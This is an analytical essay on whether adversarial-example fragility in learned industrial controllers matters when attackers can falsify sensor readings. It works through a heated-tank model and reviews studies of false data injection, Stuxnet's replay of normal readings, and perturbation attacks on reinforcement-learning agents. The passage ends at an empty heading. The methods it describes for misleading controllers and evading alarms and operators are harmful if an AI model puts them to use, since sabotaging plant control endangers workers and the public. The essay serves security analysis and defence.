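# Whether adversarial-example fragility matters when attackers can write arbitrary sensor values

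## Control loops, false measurements and small perturbations

A neural network's output can change sharply when its input changes only slightly. An adversarial example is an input chosen to exploit this weakness. Some industrial plants now use learning systems to help run their processes, and these systems take measurements such as temperature, pressure, flow and level as inputs. An attacker who has broken into a plant's sensors or network may be able to replace those measurements with any values. It is then unclear why the attacker would bother with small, well-chosen changes, or whether a neural network leaves the plant any worse off than an ordinary controller would. Both answers depend on how the plant uses its measurements.

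### The loop and what surrounds it

A continuous process, such as a refinery column or a water treatment line, runs for long periods, and its operators use control loops to try to hold certain quantities near target values, or setpoints. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the parts of a loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint, computes a correction and sends that to an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, which changes the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others. Loops can also be nested, so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of another.

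Operators watch all this on a display, where they can also change setpoints and controller parameters. Limit alarms alert them when a measurement leaves its normal range. In its guidance, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, and allows a figure of one in a hundred at best. In the simplest arrangement, the controller, display and limit alarm all use the same sensor reading, so a false reading causes errors in all three.

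A plant that could hurt people usually also has a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, logic and actuators whose only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state, often by shutting it down, when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. HSE asks for this system to be independent enough of ordinary control that one fault does not disable both, and it suggests comparing the safety sensor's reading with the control sensor's. In a plant built this way, an attacker who falsifies only the control sensor leaves the shutdown working and makes the two readings disagree.

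The shutdown system is an important protection because it limits the damage whatever kind of controller runs the loop, but it has gaps. NIST notes that designers traditionally kept safety systems physically and logically separate from control systems, but that some modern safety systems communicate with the control system, so an attacker may be able to reach one through the other. The shutdown system also doesn't prevent harm that occurs without crossing a shutdown threshold, such as spoiled product or wasted energy.

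### Three kinds of controller and where the learned ones sit

The standard industrial controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It adds up three responses to the error, the gap between setpoint and measurement. The proportional part responds to the present error. The integral part responds to the running sum of past errors, so it keeps adjusting the controller's output until no steady error remains. The derivative part responds to the error's rate of change and damps oscillation.

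At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to find the sequence of future actions that would give the best result without breaking the plant's constraints. It usually sits above the PID controllers and sends them setpoints.

A learned controller is a neural network that turns measurements into control actions or setpoints. Engineers train it to imitate an existing controller or use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score. Once trained, it can compute an action very quickly.

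Learned controllers seldom replace the bottom layer of a control system. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that PID controllers dominate there and that many reinforcement-learning methods augment them. Other methods choose setpoints one level up. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) reports few implementations on physical equipment, most of them for PID tuning or small problems such as laboratory tanks.

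The effect of a false reading depends on where the neural network sits in the control system. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used a learning agent only to find two good settings on a simulated plant. They then fixed those settings and left the remaining control to a conventional proportional-integral controller. No neural network runs in that loop, so an adversarial example has nothing to act on. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, by Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), a network receives live measurements from a simulated reactor and keeps adjusting the gains of a PID controller. A false reading can therefore change how strongly the PID controller responds, as well as the error it responds to. Where a network chooses setpoints, a false reading can lead the PID controllers below it to hold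 the process accurately at the wrong value.

Some learning systems drive actuators directly. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced with the chemical company ENEOS Materials that a plant had formally adopted a reinforcement-learning controller after the controller had run a distillation column for almost a year. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators had previously adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, and that the team first trained the system on a simulator. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as still in everyday use. The case is good evidence that learned control of real valves is practical, but weaker evidence about neural networks, because the algorithm's name, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, suggests that it uses kernel functions instead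 to fit a control rule to data.

Regulators remain wary of this arrangement. In its guidance, HSE treats a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and asks for a proper assessment of the risks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries, advises caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends that every AI-enabled process have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

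### False readings, large and small

False data injection means replacing true measurements with false ones before they reach the controller. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2017) models it with an attacker who sits between sensor and controller and adds an error to each reading. In simplified notation:

reported reading = y(k) + δ(k)

Here y(k) is the true measurement at step k and δ(k) is the attacker's error. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) instead describes the attacker as replacing the measurements from compromised sensors with chosen values. The two descriptions agree as long as δ(k) has no limit, because an attacker who knows y(k) can then produce any reported value by adding the right error.

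From here on, "write access" means the ability to make a measurement channel report any value it can carry. *Skip to Secure* (2020) points to two of the limits that even an attacker with write access faces, the range of the sensor and the saturation of the actuator. For example, a fully open valve cannot open further, whatever value the controller receives.

Research on adversarial examples instead keeps δ small. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on learned agents in which the false observation stays within a fixed distance of the true one. Often, no single input may change by more than ε. The attacker looks for the change within that limit that does the most damage to the agent's choice of action.

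*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes networks' sensitivity to small input changes mainly to their strong dependence on local gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each input) and to nonlinear features that amplify the effect. According to the paper, this weakness is most pronounced when there are many inputs. To see why the number of inputs matters, consider a unit that adds up 100 readings, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Random errors of 0.1 in every reading mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 1. If an attacker instead matches the sign of each error to the sign of its weight, the total moves by 10, even though each error is still only 0.1.

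A controller's sensitivity is how much its output changes for a given small change in its input. A controller is fragile if some small, well-chosen input changes produce large output changes. It may still work very well on unfalsified measurements, even noisy ones, because random noise seldom shifts the input in a damaging direction.

None of this yet says whether fragility makes a plant less safe. For that the comparison has to hold the attacker fixed:

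added risk = harm possible with the fragile controller − harm possible with a non-fragile one

Both terms refer to the same plant and an attacker with the same access and limits. Even for a disastrous attack, the added risk is zero if the attack would have been just as disastrous against the other controller.

### A heated tank

A small example makes these definitions concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real plant. Let x be the temperature of a heated tank in degrees Celsius above or below its setpoint, and u the heater's output above or below its usual level. From one step to the next,

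x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.1u(k)

At each step, the tank keeps nine tenths of its deviation x, and the heater adds one tenth of u. If u stays constant, x settles at the same value, so an extra 5 units of heat eventually leave the tank 5 °C too warm. Because u is limited to the range −20 to +20, the heater alone cannot hold the tank more than 20 °C from its setpoint. A limit alarm rings when the reading goes above +8 or below −8. For now the thermometer is exact, so the reading equals x unless someone falsifies it.

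Three controllers take turns at running the heater:

- The low-gain controller sets u to −2 times the reading.
- The high-gain controller sets u to −10 times the reading.
- The integral controller sets u to −2 times the reading, minus 0.4 times the sum of all readings so far.

The factors 2 and 10 are the controllers' sensitivities to the reading. If the reading is half a degree too high, the low-gain controller cuts the heater by 1 unit and the high-gain controller cuts it by 5, so the high-gain controller stands in for a fragile one. The comparison isolates sensitivity, but it is crude, because a network with hundreds of inputs may be fragile in a few directions and stable in the rest, while each tank controller has one input and a constant sensitivity.

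Now suppose warmer liquid starts to flow into the tank, with the same effect as 12 extra units of heat. If the heater stayed at its usual level, the tank would drift towards 12 °C above its setpoint, and the alarm would ring at step 11. The table gives the deviation in each case.

| Step | No control | Low gain | High gain | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 2.04 | 1.08 | 1.99 |
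| 5 | 4.91 | 3.33 | 1.09 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 7.82 | 3.89 | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| 25 | 11.14 | 4.00 | 1.09 | 0.00 |
| Final heater output | 0 | −8 | −10.9 | −12 |

All three controllers keep the tank well away from the alarm threshold. The low-gain and high-gain controllers leave it above the setpoint because they cut the heat only while the reading is above zero. With a gain of g, the tank settles where x = −gx + 12, so x = 12/(1 + g), which is 4 °C for the low-gain controller and 1.09 °C for the high-gain one. The integral controller returns the tank to the setpoint. Its running sum grows until the heater cancels the whole disturbance, then stays constant because the reading is zero.

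The high-gain controller does this job much better than the low-gain one. It is also not close to instability, because without a disturbance, and within the heater's range, each step reverses a deviation's sign and shrinks it to a tenth of its size. Sensitivity is part of what makes feedback effective, so an engineer who chose a less sensitive controller for security reasons would see larger deviations in ordinary operation.

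These calculations assume that the tank has no safety shutdown. A real tank that was dangerous at 20 °C above its setpoint should have one, with its own thermometer. The deviations calculated here and later are those an attacker could achieve before such a shutdown acted. The measure of harm is the largest true deviation the attacker can cause.

### The question

There is a strong argument that an attacker who can write any value for the tank's reading gains nothing from the controller's fragility. But real attackers may have less freedom, and three limits could change this conclusion.

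The attacker may have to keep the false reading close to the truth, say within half a degree of the actual temperature. Most of the worry about adversarial examples rests on this assumption, but it requires a reason why someone who can falsify a reading could not falsify it by more.

An alarm threshold may restrict the attacker instead. The tank's limit alarm allows any reading between −8 and +8, however far it is from the true value. A more elaborate detector compares each reading with a plant model's prediction.

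The attacker may control only some of the channels. If the tank had a second thermometer that the attacker had not tampered with, a controller that used both would still receive some accurate readings, and the damage would depend on how it combined the two.

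## The argument that write access makes fragility irrelevant

An attacker with write access to the tank's thermometer channel can turn the heater fully on by reporting a very cold tank. This works on any controller that heats a cold tank, so it seems to make no difference whether the controller also overreacts to small errors. Some researchers in control security have made a similar remark, that an attacker who controls a sensor would not stay within small bounds. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

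1. The attacker can report any value on every channel the controller reads.
2. Nothing penalises implausible readings, so no alarm, operator or detector gets in the attacker's way.
3. For each controller in the comparison, some reading produces each command the actuator can carry out.
4. The attacker knows enough to find those readings.

Write π(r) for the command a controller gives when the reading is r, y for the true measurement and ε for the largest change that counts as small. Then

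{π(r) : |r − y| ≤ ε} ⊆ {π(r) : r is any value the channel can carry}

Fragility enlarges the set of commands an attacker can cause with small changes to the sensor readings. But if every command has a reading that produces it, an attacker who can write any reading can already cause every command, whether or not the controller is fragile. The attacker can also cause any sequence of commands by choosing one at each step, and the plant responds to the commands in the same way whichever controller issued them. The worst possible harm is therefore the same for a fragile controller and a robust one, so the added risk from fragility is zero.

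This reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Each premise is false in some realistic plants, although that does not always make fragility matter.

### Unlimited writes on the tank

Suppose the tank starts at its setpoint, no warm liquid arrives, and the attacker wants to overheat the tank. The low-gain controller turns the heater fully on, to +20, when the reading is −10 or lower. The high-gain controller does so at −2 or lower. The integral controller does so immediately if the first reading is about −8.3 or lower, but any steady negative reading eventually turns the heater fully on because the running sum keeps growing. A constant reading of −1 takes 45 steps.

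If the attacker reports −15 at every step, all three controllers hold the heater at +20 from the start, and the true temperature follows the same path in each case:

x(k) = 20(1 − 0.9^k)

The tank is 8.2 °C too warm at step 5, 13.0 °C at step 10 and 18.6 °C at step 25, and the excess keeps approaching 20 °C. The added risk of the high-gain controller is therefore 20 − 20 = 0. The attacker could have overheated that controller's tank with a reading of −2, whereas the low-gain controller requires −10, but the smaller reading is no advantage to someone who can report any value. It would be an advantage if the limit alarm mattered, since −10 sets it off and −2 does not.

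Overheating the tank takes only one command, full heat. Damaging some other plant might take a particular sequence of commands, and then a controller's memory can get in the way. After 25 readings of −15, the integral controller's running sum is −375, which adds 150 units to the heat it asks for. To switch it straight to full cooling the attacker would have to report about +71, compared with +10 for the low-gain controller. If the channel cannot carry +71, the attacker has to wait. (Many industrial controllers stop the sum from growing while the actuator is at its limit, which would remove most of this delay.)

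### Stuxnet and the need to look normal

The best-known use of false readings in a real plant is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks in its code. The earlier one was designed to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop to the plant's control program, which passed them on to the operators' screens and the software alarms. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in and could not get out. The original control program kept running on the false inputs, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

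The relief valves had their own pressure controllers, which were supposed to open them when the pressure passed a threshold. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers would treat any pressure as normal. The controllers were simple threshold devices that were not fragile in the sense used here, and a false reading was enough to make them useless. Stuxnet fits the four-premise argument well in this respect.

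Stuxnet fits much less well with the premise that nothing penalises implausible readings. The attackers replayed normal data because abnormal data would have alerted people. They also had to deal with further pressure sensors where gas entered and left, which would otherwise have triggered an alarm and shut the feed valves. Langner infers from this work that the attackers knew the plant in depth, so controlling every relevant channel was hard even for them. He also argues that they avoided wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once because Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks they more likely meant to wear the rotors out early.

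The later attack was cruder. It sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a standstill before speeding them up again. It suspended the normal control program while it did this, so any screen that took its values from the controller's memory would have kept showing the old speeds. Langner points out that it did not also replay recorded readings, though many accounts say it did.

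More recent attackers have also tried to control what operators see. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on a group linked to Iran by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2023 the group was putting slogans on operators' screens. According to Unit 42, it has since begun rewriting control logic and faking the values on those screens, with US water utilities among its targets. It got in through controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. An attacker who can rewrite the control logic does not need to feed the controller deceptive inputs, whether or not the controller is fragile.

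The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers at the security company SentinelOne had uncovered fast16, malware from 2005 that tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state and quotes reporting that ranks it as the subtlest sabotage yet found in real malware. Fast16 did not falsify sensor readings or involve neural networks, but it shows that a capable attacker may prefer slightly wrong numbers where the victim would notice very wrong ones.

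The attackers in these cases did care about looking normal, which is a serious problem for the second premise. Their methods are more favourable to the argument's conclusion, because they used recordings, fake displays and altered results, and none of the accounts describes a perturbation computed against a learned model. However, this is weak evidence about plants with learned controllers, because none of the accounts mentions a learned controller among the targets.

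### Whether every controller can reach the same commands

The premise about commands can fail in a way that favours the neural network. Suppose a learned controller runs the tank's heater, and its design limits its output to between −12 and +12, just enough to cancel the warm liquid described earlier. However the attacker falsifies the reading, the heater cannot push the tank more than 12 °C above its setpoint. With an unrestricted PID controller, it can push the tank up to 20 °C above. The added risk of the learned controller is therefore 12 − 20 = −8 °C, no matter how fragile the network is within that output range.

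This advantage comes from the restriction, though, and would disappear if an engineer put the same limit on the PID controller's output. The limit would also leave the controller with nothing in reserve for a larger disturbance. Where a network only chooses setpoints for PID controllers below it, limiting the setpoints protects the plant only if the attacker cannot also falsify the readings those PID controllers use.

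The premise can also fail in the other direction. An engineer might replace a PID controller that had a tight output limit with a network that had none. False readings could then do more damage than before, even if the attacker could already write any sensor value. The added risk would come from the wider range of commands, so a network that responded very smoothly to small input changes would pose the same risk.

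The two kinds of controller also differ, less obviously, in how predictably they respond to extreme values. Each of the tank's three controllers gives more heat, up to the limit, as the reading gets colder. A network trained only on readings between, say, −8 and +8 need not behave this way at −50. Some reading may well still produce full heat, but the attacker would have to find it.

### What the attacker has to know

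The effort of finding a harmful reading differs a great deal between attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | Result on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Crude false value | Which way the controller responds | Up to 20 °C with all three controllers |
| Replay of normal readings | A recording of normal operation | Up to 12 °C if warm liquid arrives, otherwise nothing |
| Small computed error | The controller's internals or a good copy, and usually the true readings | Depends on the controller's sensitivity |

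The replay figure assumes that the recorded readings are all zero and that the integral controller's sum is zero when the attack begins. All three controllers then leave the heater at its usual level, and warm liquid moves the tank's temperature towards 12 °C, as it would with no control. Replay requires almost no knowledge, but it only conceals a disturbance. To cause one, an attacker must also do something else, as Stuxnet did with the valves.

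*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) measured how much knowledge helps an attacker against a learned controller. The controller runs the traffic lights at a simulated junction in Cologne. It receives the queue length and waiting time for each of eight lanes, 16 inputs in all, and chooses which directions get a green light. In the main experiments, the attacker can falsify queue lengths on only one of the four roads into the junction and can only add vehicles, up to ten per lane. The table shows the average waiting time over all vehicles.

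| Attack | Knowledge of the controller | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 s |
| Add a random number of vehicles | None | 9.8 s |
| Use an imitation of the controller | Its past choices, seen from one road | 15.4 s |
| Always add the maximum | None | 17.5 s |
| Compute the change from the network's weights | Full | 17.0 s |
| The same, but on all inputs and in both directions | Full | 56.4 s |

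The last two figures come from a separate set of runs, in which the imitation-based attack reached 16.4 s. Always reporting the longest queue allowed did as much harm as an attack with full access to the network. Saleh and colleagues explain that when an attacker can only add vehicles, it is obvious in advance which way to push the readings, so the attacker has nothing more to learn from a model of the controller. This is good evidence that a crude false reading can work on a neural network as well as on a PID controller, at least within the range of values the channel normally carries.

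The jump to 56.4 s is harder to interpret because the attacker in that row has both wider access and full knowledge, and Saleh and colleagues did not test one with the same access and no knowledge. They read the jump as a sign that the limits on what the attacker can falsify matter more than knowledge. But knowledge could help an attacker with many channels much more than one with few. If each of the 16 inputs can go up or down by the full amount, there are 65,536 combinations, and blind guessing is unlikely to find the best one. Someone who only understood traffic lights might still guess a good one, for instance by hiding the long queues and inventing others.

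A fixed-time signal, which takes no measurements and so cannot be misled by false ones, gave an average wait of 38.9 s at the same junction. Even when the crude attacker could add twenty vehicles per lane, the learned controller's average wait rose only to 28.4 s. Of the attacks in the table, only the one on all inputs made the learned controller perform worse than the fixed-time signal.

Computing a small error that fools a model requires much more than write access. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite an evaluation in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had incomplete knowledge of the model, against 100% with full knowledge. They add that anyone with full knowledge has probably broken into the organisation already and has easier ways to do harm. In their medical example,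 an intruder could alter a patient's record rather than subtly alter a scan so that a model misdiagnoses cancer. In a plant, an intruder who can copy the model's weights from a control server may well be able to send commands to the actuators from there.

Knowledge helps an attacker more when the attack has to avoid detection. *Baiting AI* (2026) tested attacks on simulated industrial processes that changed only the timing of legitimate signals. It reports that full knowledge gave the stealthiest attacks, because the attacker could better model what the detectors would notice. The premises about plausibility and knowledge are therefore linked, since an attacker can rely on a crude, easily found value only if nobody is checking the readings.

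### The wider case against small perturbations

Doubts about small perturbations also arise outside industrial control. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed a large body of work on defending models against them and asked which real attacks these defences would stop. They sorted attackers by the inputs they can submit. The most restricted attacker is given a genuine input and can change it only in ways no person could detect. Others can submit any input that looks genuine, or any that keeps certain content, as a spam email must still deliver its advertisement. The least restricted attacker can submit any input at all.

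Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Researchers most often cited a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Often the attacker doesn't need to alter anything, because a model that errs on some ordinary inputs will eventually err for anyone who keeps submitting them.

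The four-premise argument assumes an attacker who may submit any input. Alarms and watchful operators force the attacker to submit inputs that look genuine, but those inputs need not be close to the true values. A reading of 0 looks normal even when the tank is really at +15. So showing that a plant's attackers must be plausible is not enough to show that they must make small changes, and a defence against small changes may do nothing to stop them. Gilmer and colleagues give an example from image recognition. A leading defence for handwritten digit recognition had withstood many attempts to break it within its design limit, a cap on how far any single pixel may change. It failed every time when they changed the background freely and left the digit readable.

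Their main finding, from 2018, rests on an unsuccessful search, mostly among systems that handle images, sound or software, so it does not rule out an industrial case. They also accept that attackers often benefit from being harder to notice, because the attack is then easier to deny and can be used for longer.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. (An attacker can use a network's gradients to find which small change does the most damage.) In slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures of AI systems, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples. They also obtained from a security company about 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector had been unsure about in a single month. Most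 were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The tricks used in a small subset of the rest had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few attempts as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Their explanation is that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources. This is plausible, and it suits a plant where a false value takes no effort to compute. But the evidence has gaps. A victim may never realise that a small perturbation caused an error, in which case no database will contain it, and phishing pages are very different from industrial sensors. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems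 that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder doing so, but it takes the point from Apruzzese and colleagues and so adds little independent support.

Raff and colleagues turn the matter into a comparison of costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model errs no more often under attack than otherwise. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth having only when

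z < pA

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse overall than the standard one. Robust models also cost far more to train, and Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that an error under attack costs the same as an ordinary one. If it costs 100 times as much, the same formula allows an accuracy loss of about 48 percentage points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that such costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and unequal costs seem the more natural assumption for a plant where an attack could wreck equipment. Under unlimited write access, however, the costs don't matter. The attacker defeats the robust model too, so its lower accuracy brings no benefit and the ordinary model is better.

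### Replies

Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their advice to ignore robustness for governments, whose adversaries include other states that can pursue many routes at once, for banks, and for companies whose models end up inside other companies' products. Industrial plants arguably belong on this list too, since states are thought to be behind the attacks on water utilities. Raff and colleagues also expect that if a company fixes only its ordinary security problems, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest attack left. The same could happen at a plant. Once its operators have secured most channels and added good detectors, the only attackers who can still get in may be those working within tight limits, and a fragility that was harmless before would begin to matter.

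In the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, co-author Goodfellow disagrees with the others' suggestion that a model with errors across more of its possible inputs should be easier to attack. He argues that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Small changes computed from gradients do well on all three, even though they make up a vanishing fraction of possible inputs. This is a good reason not to judge a learned controller by its average behaviour. But it doesn't apply to an attacker with unlimited writes, who can find a harmful reading without relying on errors of this kind.

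Small changes might also appeal to an attacker who knows nothing about a plant's detectors, because a reading very close to the true one will usually pass any check that the true one would pass. Replaying recorded readings can hide an attack similarly well with less work, if the attacker controls every channel.

Another defence of this research, which depends little on what attackers prefer, is that a small perturbation can prove a guarantee false. Suppose an engineer states that an error of half a degree in the reading will never move the tank's heater by more than 2 units. The low-gain controller meets this guarantee, but a single reading half a degree too high refutes it for the high-gain one. In a network with many inputs, thousands of random-noise tests could miss the one combination of errors that breaks the guarantee, whereas an adversarial search looks for it directly.

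Gilmer and colleagues trace the usual test of robustness to the idea that a small enough change to an input should leave the right answer the same. This lets researchers check a model automatically on new inputs close to ones they have already labelled. The test's inventors meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. Raff and colleagues also defend the research for what it reveals about what models learn, but deny that this alone makes deployed systems safer.

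The guarantee is useful to a plant even if no attacker ever appears. Thermometers drift and technicians miscalibrate them, so an engineer needs to know how far the heater setting could move if small errors in several instruments combined in the worst way.

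## What small errors around the true value do to learned controllers

Suppose the attacker has to keep every false reading r close to the true measurement y, so that at every step k

|r(k) − y(k)| ≤ ε

The limit ε is the furthest the attacker can move a reading from its true value. A detector that compares readings with a model's prediction limits their distance from the prediction instead, which gives the attacker different options. For a controller with many inputs, researchers usually scale the inputs to a common range and apply the same ε to each. A controller's fragility is much more likely to matter when errors are limited to ε around the true value than when the attacker has unlimited write access.

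### Where the limit could come from

Some attackers can disturb a sensor without controlling what it reports. An attacker who placed a heat source near the tank's thermometer could make it read a few degrees too high, but the reading would still rise and fall with the tank's temperature.

Data the attacker cannot alter can also limit how far a false reading can be from the true value. Suppose the plant has a second thermometer that the attacker cannot reach, and rejects the first one's reading whenever the two differ by more than 1 °C. If the second thermometer can be wrong by up to 0.3 °C, the plant will accept a false reading only if it is within 1.3 °C of the true temperature.

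In much of the research, though, the limit is assumed rather than imposed by a particular sensor or check. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides the formal setting. It adapts the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. In the state-adversarial version, an adversary replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), before the agent chooses its action, but the action takes effect in the true state s. The adversary must pick ν(s) from a set B(s), which usually contains only near neighbours of s. Zhang and colleagues restrict the adversary because without bounds the problem "can become trivial", a reason close to the argument from unlimited write access.

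They also show that the best policy can change when an adversary misreports the states. In a three-state example, the policy that is best with true observations then gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. In some cases, no policy is best in every state.

Other studies keep the error small so that nobody notices it. Wu and colleagues describe attackers as minimising how perceptible their changes are to people and monitoring systems, but this is the attacker's choice. For example, Cash, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems*, put two small computers between a temperature sensor and its controller. They could have reported any temperature, but they reasoned that minor changes to the data would not give the attack away. Keeping the error small did not hide the intrusion, because the extra hardware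 altered the timing of messages, and a classifier trained on that timing reached a detection rate of 100% with five minutes of traffic.

The size of the budget is often somewhat arbitrary too. *Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) looks for the false room temperatures that would wear out a heat pump fastest. It allows errors of up to 5 degrees either way, which is not small for a room. It attacks model predictive control and a conventional proportional-integral controller, neither of which is learned.

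### Output, state and harm

A false reading changes the controller's output, which may change the plant's state, which may cause harm. These effects can differ greatly in size, and a large change in output is the easiest to demonstrate.

The heated tank shows how far apart they can be. Let the tank start at its setpoint, and let the attacker make the thermometer read 1 °C too low at every step. A controller with gain K then sets the heater to u = −K(x − 1), where x is the true deviation. The tank settles where x = u, so

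x = K/(1 + K)

The integral controller keeps adding heat until the reading is zero, which happens when the tank is exactly 1 °C too warm. The last column of the table gives the largest deviation if the attacker can also change the error at each step, keeping it within ±1 °C.

| Controller | First change in heater output | Settled deviation, constant error | Largest deviation, varying error |
|---|---|---|---|
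| Low gain (K = 2) | 2 units | 0.67 °C | 0.67 °C |
| High gain (K = 10) | 10 units | 0.91 °C | 1.10 °C |
| Integral | 2.4 units | 1.00 °C | 1.15 °C |

The high-gain controller's output moves five times as far as the low-gain controller's, but the most harm an attacker can do rises only from 0.67 to 1.10 °C. The high-gain controller adds no more risk than the integral controller, which is much less sensitive at first. Feedback keeps these differences small because the false reading still moves with the tank's temperature. As the tank warms, the reading rises and the controller cuts the heat. An attacker with unlimited write access can break that link, and all three tanks then approach 20 °C.

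A neural network could be far more fragile than any of these controllers. It could behave exactly like the low-gain controller on true readings, yet have an output that a 1 °C error can raise by up to W units at any temperature. If the attacker gets the full W at every step, the tank settles where x = −2x + W, which is W/3. That is 0.67 °C for W = 2, the same as for the low-gain controller, 4 °C for W = 12, and 20 °C for W = 60, the most the heater can cause. So if some reading within 1 °C of the true value always produces full heat, an attacker limited to 1 °C errors can do as much harm as one with unlimited write access, and the added risk over the low-gain controller is 20 − 0.67 = 19.33 °C.

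This assumes no alarm stops the attack. The false readings must stay within 1 °C of the true temperature, so they rise as the tank warms. The limit alarm therefore sounds by step 6 at the latest, when the tank is 9.4 °C too warm. An attacker who wanted to keep the alarm silent could not make the tank more than 9 °C too warm.

It also assumes that the attacker can push the output in the same direction at every step. If the false readings made the heater alternate between full heat and full cooling, the output would change as much as possible, but the tank would stay within 2 °C of its setpoint and settle into swings of about 1 °C.

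Engineers would probably notice a controller this fragile if it read a single thermometer, because ordinary sensor noise would make the heater's output jump around. They might not notice if it had hundreds of inputs, because random errors mostly cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues prove a link between output and harm, but it runs in one direction only. In simplified form,

largest loss of value ≤ α × largest change in the action probabilities

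Here value is the expected total of all future rewards, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. The change in the action probabilities runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward possible in one step. If no allowed error can change the controller's actions much, an attacker limited to those errors can't reduce its reward much. But a controller may change its actions a great deal and still lose almost no reward.

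The bound is also very loose. With the common choice γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest one-step reward, but no attack can cause a loss of more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore useful only when errors change the action probabilities by less than about 1%.

Their experiments on simulated robots show the same gap between how much an attack changes the controller's output and how much harm it does. One attack looks for the error that changes the output most. Another learns to estimate how much reward each action leads to, then looks for the error that produces a poor action. Both have the same limit on error size, 0.05 on scaled inputs for the walker and 0.075 for the other two robots. The table gives the average reward of controllers with no special training against attacks.

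| Simulated robot | No attack | Random errors | Largest output change | Aimed at low reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On the walker, the attack on the output reduced the reward by about 3%, hardly more than random errors did, while the attack on reward reduced it by 80%. On the humanoid, the two attacks did similar damage. An engineer who tested only for large changes in output would therefore have found the weakness in the humanoid but not in the walker.

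Some systems also recover from errors less well than the tank does. A robot that has fallen over, for example, usually can't get back to where it was. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations compound over a run, unlike in image classification. They compound less in the tank because it loses a tenth of its deviation at every step and its controller corrects much of the rest.

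### A battery in a simulated house

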